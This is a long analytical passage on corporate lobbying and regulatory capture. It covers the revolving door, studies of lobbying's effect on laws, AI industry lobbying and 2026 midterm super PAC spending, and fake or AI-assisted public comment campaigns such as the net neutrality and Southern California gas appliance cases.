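Most lobbyists never worked for a member of Congress. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) covers the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, too little to buy much, so they took it as a sign of an existing relationship. They counted lobbyists as specialists if the same issue made up at least a quarter of their work, measured in dollars, every year.

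Their main test looks at whether lobbyists change issues when politicians change committees. If a congressman moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells access to the congressman should start working on defence. On average, a politician and a lobbyist picked at random shared 0.16 new issues after such a move. Connected pairs shared between 17% and 77% more, depending on how the researchers controlled for other differences among lobbyists and among politicians. Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party, and specialists did so less than other lobbyists.

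Politicians mostly had connections to lobbyists from their own party, but they made more exceptions for specialists. About 26% of the specialists connected to a politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. One would expect this if politicians wanted information, because an expert with the opposite bias can expose an ally's exaggerations. It is hard to explain if lobbying consists only of trading favours. Specialists from the other party were still rare, making up 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, compared with 59.1% for non-specialists from the same party.

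Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. A lobbying contract cost 3% to 5% more if the team included a specialist in one of the contract's issues, and 8% to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with one of those issues. The average contract report was worth $63,200, so a connection added at least $5,056 per report, or more than $116,000 a year over the 23 or more reports that a lobbyist typically worked on. When the researchers estimated each lobbyist's own contribution to the price, specialists earned no premium.

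Republican lobbyists also earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans controlled the government. But when spending on an issue rose sharply, lobbyists who specialized in it earned no more than before, because non-specialists took much of the new work.

The donation measure is rough, capturing only 40.5% of the pairs of former aides and politicians that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had studied. When Bertrand and colleagues used those pairs instead of donations, they found no significantly greater overlap between the issues the lobbyist and the politician worked on. Some former aides may have lost touch with the politicians they had worked for, or may have had other connections that mattered more.

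Information may be valuable to politicians even though specialists earn only a low premium, because prices reflect scarcity and companies may already have plenty of information from their own scientists and lawyers. They lack someone whom a busy legislator will believe. John Boehner, later Speaker of the House, said in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices every day were "complete mysteries" to them, and that only long-standing relationships let members tell the honest from the dishonest. On this view, connections let companies use their information advantage. Bertrand and colleagues looked for direct evidence that expertise is worth more when a lobbyist also has connections and found none, although the expert and the well-connected person may often be different members of the same team.

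### Careers between government and lobbying

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the industries they regulated or legislated for. Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress* reports that 86 (43%) of the 198 members of Congress who left office between 1998 and 2004 became registered lobbyists. The count excludes members who died or moved to another federal post. Some people move in both directions. Jon Kyl left a lobbying job at Covington and Burling, the law firm that had managed the tobacco industry's Japanese smoking study, to fill John McCain's Senate seat after McCain died. He served for four months and returned to the firm.

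The prospect of a lobbying job may affect people while they are still in government. If an aide's connection to a senator is valuable only while the senator is in office, the aide has reason to leave early and sell it. Draca suggests that public service may then attract people who are good at building relationships, rather than people with ability or convictions. An aide who hopes to join a lobbying firm also has reason to please its clients. This incentive is close to the promise of a later job in Laffont and Tirole's model. But the revenue figures alone cannot show whether aides behave differently before they leave.

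Congress tried to slow the revolving door in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which bars staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employer for a year after they leave. Elisa Wirsching examined records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold after the law passed. Staff who stayed under it were more likely to become lobbyists, and those who did brought in considerably more revenue. Evidently some of them, or the members who set their pay, valued the ability to lobby immediately more than a higher government salary.

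Lobbying records also omit some people involved in lobbying. The law requires people to register only if they spend more than a fifth of their working time lobbying, so a former official can advise clients on strategy without appearing in any report. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2020) estimates that unregistered former congressional officials could account for 4.9% of the growth in lobbying revenues, compared with 24.0% for registered ones. According to the paper, an effect this large is hard to explain if the unregistered officials spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying.

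### Whether lobbying changes laws

Investors seem to think that lobbying is profitable for companies. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* found that around the passage of the 2007 law, share prices fell more at companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their size. But investors could be wrong about the value of lobbying, as could the clients who pay for it.

Measuring the effect of lobbying on legislation requires knowing what would have happened without it. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. Kang counted individual provisions instead of bills because provisions often move from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar energy failed with one energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Only 45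 of the 538 policies were enacted, and 72% never reached the floor of either house, so a study of votes would have missed most of the proposals.

Lobbying reports give one total for everything a client lobbied on, so Kang could not see how much anyone spent on a particular policy. She built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide which policies to lobby on and how much to spend. She then looked for the policy values and effects of spending that best reproduced what the coalitions actually did and what happened to the policies.

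She estimates that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42. Where coalitions lobbied on both sides, about a fifth of their efforts cancelled out. Yet the average return on the spending was 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much. For example, if a coalition spends $300,000 and raises the chance of a $750 million subsidy by 0.1 percentage points, its expected gain is $750,000. That leaves a profit of $450,000, or 150% of the spending.

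The estimated return depends partly on the model's assumption that each coalition spends until the last dollar brings in just one dollar. Earlier dollars bring in more, so the average return comes out well above zero. A company that lobbied out of habit, or because its lobbyists had oversold their services, would look in this model like a company that valued the policy highly. Kang checked her values against 27 policies that authorised a specific sum of federal money, mostly for renewable energy. Those sums averaged $736 million, close to her estimate of $770 million for a policy aimed at the renewables coalition. This makes her values plausible but does not test the effect of the lobbying.

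The small effect is also uncertain because none of the 78 policies that no coalition lobbied on became law, while the model predicts that about four would have. Perhaps lobbying matters more than the model estimates, at least in getting Congress to notice a proposal, or perhaps nobody lobbied on proposals that had no chance of passing. Kang warns that her results do not mean a ban on lobbying would change nothing, since companies may also influence which proposals are introduced.

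Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) found a much bigger effect when they studied a single large bill, Waxman–Markey, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. The University of Chicago's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it over two years, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in that period. Meng and Rode combined lobbying records with a forecast of how the bill would affect each listed company's value. This let them sort companies into expected winners and losers and compare how effective each group's lobbying was.

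Firms expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying than firms expected to lose, but the losers' spending was more effective. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode put the expected social cost of this drop at $60 billion. That implies the bill was worth about $460 billion to society, so a different estimate of the avoided climate damage would change the cost. The probabilities are also hard to check, because a bill passes or fails only once.

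The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a coalition in Kang's data typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars on a policy that would almost certainly fail anyway, whereas companies spent hundreds of millions on Waxman–Markey, whose fate was open. Both studies also find that lobbying works better against a proposal than for it. In Kang's model, $3 million from a lone supporter raises a policy's chances by at most 0.05 percentage points, while the same sum from a lone opponent lowers them by up to 1.2 percentage points. But the margin of error on the second figure includes zero, and Kang notes that the difference may disappear under a different equation for the effect of spending.

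Opponents of a policy change are likely to have an advantage over its supporters. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues over four years and interviewed the main advocates on each. According to Kang's summary, lobbying had little effect overall, but having more resources than the other side was modestly linked to success for groups that defended existing policy. Supporters of a change have to win attention and then get it past every committee, both houses and the president, while opponents need to stop it only once. They can often do so by warning of unforeseeable consequences. Creating doubt, as the tobacco companies did, is therefore more useful for delaying a law than for passing one.

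Campaign gifts seem to buy even less. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed the research in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Most studies that try to isolate the effect of gifts on legislators' votes find it very small. If gifts could reliably buy policies worth billions, companies should be giving far more than they do. Ansolabehere and his colleagues concluded that people give mainly as a way of taking part in politics. A gift may still help a donor get a meeting, which a later field experiment tested directly, and studies of votes miss the behind-the-scenes help that Hall and Deardorff describe.

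### When influence counts as capture

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, even a large effect of lobbying on a law counts as capture only if policy also moved away from the public interest and the industry intended that shift. Moss and Carpenter stress that an industry's gain from a decision doesn't prove either condition.

In 1927, the new US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. The decision limited competition for existing stations, and scholars long treated it as a classic case of regulatory capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. That makes it hard to show that policy moved away from the public interest. They also found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to exert improper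 influence, so the case fails to show intent as well.

Capture is harder to show at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the Interior Department abolished it after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The oil industry did press the agency, and many people regard it as a model of capture. But Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. If Congress wanted more drilling, an agency that encouraged drilling was partly doing its job. To prove capture, one would have to show that the industry pushed the agency further than elected officials wanted, or that it had got those officials to want more drilling.

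Whether capture is weak or strong depends on how much the rule would have been worth without it. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million. If industry influence destroys $30 million of the benefits, the public still gains $10 million, so the capture is weak. If a different rule would have brought a net benefit of only $10 million, influence that destroys $15 million makes the rule harmful, so the capture is strong even though the industry did half as much damage. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think companies now more often try to weaken or avoid rules than to obtain rules that keep out competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

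### Claims of capture in AI policy

People in AI policy accuse one another of both kinds of capture. Critics of OpenAI and its investors say these companies want to avoid regulation. Critics of Anthropic say it wants rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

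In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to catalogue the first kind. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contested interpretation of laws on matters like privacy and copyright.

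This is useful for deciding what to investigate. It shows that journalists reported many kinds of industry influence around these events, and which kinds they reported most. But it cannot show how common each kind is, because public arguments are much easier to report than private meetings or job offers. It also does not compare the companies with civil society groups, which promote narratives and lobby officials too.

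Few of the instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard on their own. A company that says regulation stifles innovation is making an argument, which may be right or wrong, and a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law by doing so. Birhane and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. This shift in policy meets more of the standard, but meeting it fully would require evidence that AI companies caused the shift, rather than, for example, worries about Europe's slow growth.

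In an earlier study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 who had watched policymaking from the inside, and nearly all named agenda-setting as a way industry influences US policy. They may know of influence that the press never reports, but the suspicions of 17 experts cannot establish what companies achieved.

The claim that supporters of safety rules want to keep out competitors needs the same kind of proof. A rule that keeps out competitors would probably cost small developers more than large ones, relative to their size. New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports, applies to large developers, so it is a poor example. A licence that every developer had to obtain would be a better one. Even then, a company may support a rule both because it believes in the rule and because its rivals would suffer more, and its public statements are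 not enough to distinguish the two motives.

Some critics accuse funders of regulatory capture. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that a group funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports research on AI risks, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. This fits Hall and Deardorff's description of free help for legislators, and it can affect which risks an office takes seriously. It would count as regulatory capture only if the foundation was acting for a regulated industry. But voters have as much reason to want to know when a foundation pays for a legislator's advisers as when a company does.

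### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's election spending was much more visible than its lobbying. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, reports, using a count by the writer Molly White, that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million is higher because it counts donations, including those to groups that do not disclose their donors.

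Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, funded by investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that its strategy includes defeating lawmakers who push for tougher rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

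The networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores came second, so Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

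Stan's two figures for this race add up to about $23.1 million, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million in federal election records for the same two networks. Both articles appeared long after the primary, so later spending cannot explain the gap. If the $8.1 million is right, Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Bores's side, which suggests that most of the gap comes from Public First's "about $15 million". That figure may include money that Sledge did not count as direct campaign spending, but neither writer says so. On either total, this primary accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million.

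Both networks became more cautious afterwards. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway, so its overall win rate is weak evidence of its influence. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans that either network backed also lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

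These campaigns had plenty of money but no information advantage. Voters already had opinions about data centres and jobs, and a candidate's opponents could find out who was paying for the advertisements and use that against the candidate. DuPont had blood data that the EPA did not know existed, so nobody could point out what it had left out. The comparison is only suggestive, because many things besides AI money decided these elections, including a poor year for Republicans in close races. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

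Altman may have been judging the super PAC too narrowly, because a super PAC can also influence legislators it never targets. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor the next AI bill, and that decision would not appear in election results or lobbying reports. Researchers would have to compare what legislators proposed before and after the primary to detect this effect, and preferably ask them the reasons for any change.

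## Public comments on proposed rules, genuine and manufactured

Lobbying reports leave out what the lobbyist asked for, so researchers cannot compare the request with the result. The notice-and-comment process is better documented. The agency publishes its proposal, posts most of the comments it receives on a public website, and then publishes the final rule with a discussion of those comments. A researcher can check whether a company asked for a change and whether the agency made it.

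A match does not prove that the comment caused the change, since the agency may have changed its mind independently or the company may have made the same point in a private meeting. The files can also miss influence. A company that won over the agency before the agency wrote the proposal would have no changes left to request, so it would appear to have had no effect.

### Whether agencies act on business comments

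In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of an advantage for business. The rules in the sample drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so the result is weak evidence about the rare rules that attract thousands or millions.

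*Comments that Count* (2026) finds something similar at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. When the Commission wrote corporate governance rules, it was more likely to cite letters from listed companies and to make the changes they wanted, particularly changes that favoured managers.

But an agency can cite a comment without acting on it. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding text separately from the agency's explanation of the rule. About two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. If so, researchers who count citations may overestimate how much commenters influence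 rules.

*When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with large economic effects, fits this explanation. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, but they granted requests for clearer wording much more often than requests for a different policy. They replied in most detail to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed policy in response.

Comments may account for only a small part of what changes between a proposal and a final rule. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided EPA rules into the separate obligations they impose and matched each comment to the obligations it addressed. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. A comment can still matter indirectly, for example if a general complaint about cost leads the agency to drop a reporting duty the complaint never mentioned. But the finding makes it seem unlikely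 that comments are the main reason rules change.

Some of the other changes come from the White House budget office's review. In *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), researchers who compared draft rules with the issued versions report that the text changed more when more groups lobbied during this review. Rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. Public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, too few for a fair comparison. This lobbying does not appear in the comment files.

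### Charities that comment like their donors

An official who discounts a company's comment as self-interested may believe the same point when a charity makes it. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether companies benefit from this. They matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from corporate foundations. Their data include 892 large companies that commented at least once, of which 532 had a foundation. The data also include about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented.

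In a given year, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%. This estimate compares each pair only with itself over time, so it isn't affected by a drug company that always funds the same health charity and always comments on the same rules. The increase is 46% in a stricter version that also accounts for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active. In that version, donations made the year after the comment showed no such link, which suggests that a long-standing shared interest doesn't fully explain the increase.

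After a donation, the nonprofit's comments also became slightly more similar in wording to the donor's, by about 6% of a standard deviation relative to what was usual for that pair. This result was on the edge of statistical significance. Because two comments can use the same words and still disagree, the researchers also compared how negative each one was. They found no sign that nonprofits were using their donors' words to argue the opposite case.

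In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to credit for poor and minority families. The next year both commented on a proposed rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on all but the safest mortgages, and they both wanted more loans to be exempt. Bertrand and colleagues do not allege any deception. The Institute had its own reason to object, because a loan would have needed a 20% down payment to be exempt, and many of the families it represents could not afford one.

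As in this example, it is hard to tell from the study whether companies are buying comments that nonprofits would not otherwise have written or giving nonprofits that already agree with them the money to speak up. The second practice is industrial selection applied to advocacy. Bertrand and colleagues point out that it can also mislead an agency, because an official who does not know about the grant will take the nonprofit's decision to comment as independent evidence that the issue matters. At least one company understood the advantage of hiding its role. A Monsanto executive, discussing scientists and others who might defend the company's weedkiller, wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

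When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule as its donor, the agency's published discussion was closer to the donor's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, than expected from other companies' comments on that rule. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion also cited the donor 33% more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change either result. But both results concern the agency's explanation of the rule, not the binding text, and Love's study shows how often the two differ. The grants seem to have bought attention, but it is unclear whether they changed the rules. The scale of such giving may be larger than the data suggest, because researchers cannot trace gifts that a company or its executives make directly.

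### Citations in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence commenters give to agencies that are considering rules for AI. The researchers searched the Federal Register and selected 40 dockets (files for a single proposed rule or request for information) from ten agencies. All 40 were closely related to AI and had received a government response, such as guidance or a report. From the 13,698 comments in these dockets, the researchers removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments.

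The researchers then looked for the citations, which commenters put in hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They marked up 101 comments by hand and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model separate instructions for each citation style. Tested against the hand-marked comments, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, using simple rules and databases of academic papers where they could. For the remaining 2,714 citations, they had Claude Opus 5 search the web. They kept its high-confidence answers, which covered half of these citations, and sorted the rest themselves. They checked 623 of the high-confidence answers, and 620 were right.

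The table gives the results for comments of equal length. The last column shows each ratio multiplied by four, the number of citations the statistical model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
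| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites.

AI companies' public comments cite unusually few sources, which is evidence against a simple form of information capture in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They add that the low figures are hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

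The result is weaker evidence about Wagner's theory than it first appears. She was concerned with the total amount an agency has to read, which the researchers deliberately set aside by comparing comments of equal length. They also left out supplementary attachments, such as reports and research papers, where one might expect a company to put most of its material. They counted trade associations separately from businesses, although the associations often represent them. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, and government resources more than twice as often. A company may send a short letter with few sources because its association is handling the legal argument.

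Citations are also a poor measure of an information advantage, because commenters can cite only what someone has published. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, or keep quiet about them, as DuPont did with its blood data, and a citation count would miss both. A comment with many citations can also be one-sided, since selective sharing relies entirely on genuine studies. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of source, but they did not examine what the groups used the citations to argue. A group could cite a court ruling, a government report and ten journal articles that all favour its side.

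The researchers expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. Only 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of the self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities, although the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

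Nobody can yet say whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one. AI companies can also reach officials through private meetings, testimony to Congress and the press, and Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage in those channels. A company with good access through them has little reason to put its best arguments in a public docket, where critics can answer them.

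### Fake comments on net neutrality

Tran and colleagues discarded mass letters partly because earlier research had found that they have little measurable influence on federal rules. Organising such letters is an ordinary political tactic. Public interest groups sponsor the overwhelming majority of these letters, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a study of campaigns that put public pressure on US agencies. Astroturfing, by contrast, is a paid campaign made to look like spontaneous public opinion, sometimes using the names of people who never agreed to take part.

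The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that about 18 million of them were fake.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per comment. The campaign hired six "lead generators", companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering gift cards and other prizes.

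BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* follows one part of the chain. A political consultancy working for the coalition passed the job to a second company, which gave it to a small advertising firm in California. The firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign a comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from breached data posted online the year before. It took most of the rest from records it had supplied for an earlier campaign.

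The investigators found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. Fortune (2021) reports that the companies had therefore not broken New York law. Three of the lead generators, which Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* names as Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. The penalty was slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The companies that funded the campaign paid none of it, because hiring through several layers of contractors had kept them from being liable.

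Internal documents show that the campaign's organisers wanted to give the Commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai had proposed the repeal himself and did not need persuading. The comments were closer to the free help for allies that Hall and Deardorff describe, though they were largely fraudulent. The Commission repealed the rules, but it would probably have done so without the campaign.

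Millions of fake comments also supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them. One person with simple software and invented names could therefore nearly match a multimillion-dollar industry campaign, several years before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 it was already easy to submit comments in bulk, but still difficult to make them look as though different people had written them.

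### The Southern California vote on gas appliances

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to encourage electric heating. The rules would have required manufacturers to raise the zero-emission share of their furnace and water heater sales from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee on each gas model, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Opponents put the cost at $7 billion.

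The board rejected the rules 7–5. It then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. It normally gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Los Angeles Times reporters later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign.

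The district's staff were suspicious and wrote to about 175 of the senders to ask whether the emails were theirs, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Unless those people had forgotten, the three denials show that some emails were unauthorised, but not how many. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers writing. The district itself said it had received too few answers to draw a definite conclusion.

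AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters in place of identical form letters, but the company did not answer the reporters' questions, and the district did not establish that AI had written the emails. The headline "AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision" is stronger than the evidence, both on whether AI wrote the comments and on whether they affected the decision. Whether AI wrote an email matters less than whether the named sender agreed to it. A resident who approves an AI draft has expressed an opinion, but an email that a campaign sends in someone's name without permission doesn't express that person's opinion, even if a human wrote it.

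Klink did not say who had paid or how much. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company openly opposed the rules and belonged to a coalition that campaigned against them, so it is an obvious suspect. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients, and no published document shows that the gas company paid for the emails.

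Klink's defence is that the district did a poor job of telling millions of residents what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick helped people learn about the rules and contact the board. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people. If so, the campaign would have needed only about one in 25 of them to respond, which is possible for a rule that affects heating bills.

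People inside the agency told the reporters the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Two members switching sides would have reversed it, so a modest influence could have been enough. But the board was also under a lot of other pressure. Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US Attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue if the board passed them. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban. Members who spoke at the meeting worried about the cost to households.

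Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, two of the board members who opposed the rules, gave their own explanation ten days later in Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025). They wrote that the board had not rejected a regulation against its staff's advice in more than 25 years. They credited residents, mayors and business groups, and did not mention the emails. They also said more than 250 people had spoken against the rules, whereas the reporters counted about 250 speakers across both sides. Politicians have little reason to credit a paid email campaign for their own votes, so the omission doesn't show whether the emails had any effect. But Nguyen and Rodriguez had been rallying opposition themselves for months, and the emails can hardly have changed their minds. If the emails mattered, it was by worrying undecided members.

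An elected board is probably easier to influence with mass comments than a federal agency. The agency must answer the arguments it receives, and more copies of the same argument give it nothing new to answer. A mayor who sits on an air quality board wants to know how many voters are angry, and judges that by the number of emails.

### The Bay Area letters and possible remedies

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the local air district was preparing to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about the rule in the names of local people. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The letters cited the cost to homeowners and asked for more economic analysis before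 the rule took effect. According to Planning Magazine, some of the residents say they never commented.

In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Council claimed victory. The Council's spokesman said that it supports incentives for cleaner technology but opposes mandates. Green found in lobbying disclosures that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 between April and June, while the Council was campaigning against the rule. Chevron belongs to the Council and runs a refinery that the district regulates. Chevron did not respond to Green, and the Council did not answer questions about how it had used the money. The payment shows that Chevron supported the group, but not that it paid for the letters or knew about them.

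The Bay Area campaign was much smaller than the one in Los Angeles, but 85 varied letters may be harder to spot than 20,000. The letters also asked for further study, which officials find easy to grant. Such a request sounds reasonable and delays regulation, much as the tobacco companies' calls for more research did.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports the rules, has called for the state's attorney general to investigate. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) summarises reporting that regulators in Ohio have done little about apparently fake comments against renewable energy. In North Carolina, county commissioners grew suspicious of similar emails, also sent through CiviClick, that supported a gas pipeline. Individuals can use such tools too. A British service automatically sends residents' objections to housing projects.

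California has required automated accounts to identify themselves in some political and commercial settings since 2019, but that law does not mention AI. In February 2026, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. The bill would also specify that AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's open meeting and public records laws.

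The bill would make clear that an AI agent has no right to be heard on its own account. It would do less about a campaign like the one in Los Angeles, where every email carried a person's name and the agency could not tell who or what had written it. Agencies and researchers have usually identified mass campaigns by looking for near-identical text, but a language model can easily make each letter different. Checking identity is more promising, because a model cannot supply the consent of a real resident. The South Coast district is considering a system to verify that a human sent each comment. Planners quoted by Planning Magazine suggest asking for no more than a ZIP code, since people may not comment if they have to give much personal information. But asking for a ZIP code would not have stopped the advertising firm in 2017, which had stolen addresses along with the names.

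## Court records: lawsuits as a means of influence

A company that cannot persuade an agency to change a rule can still ask a court to strike it down. It can also use lawsuits to keep its files private, challenge unwelcome science or burden its critics with legal bills. Court records document these methods in sworn testimony and reasoned rulings. But they mainly cover disputes that did not settle, and companies often influence which ones do.

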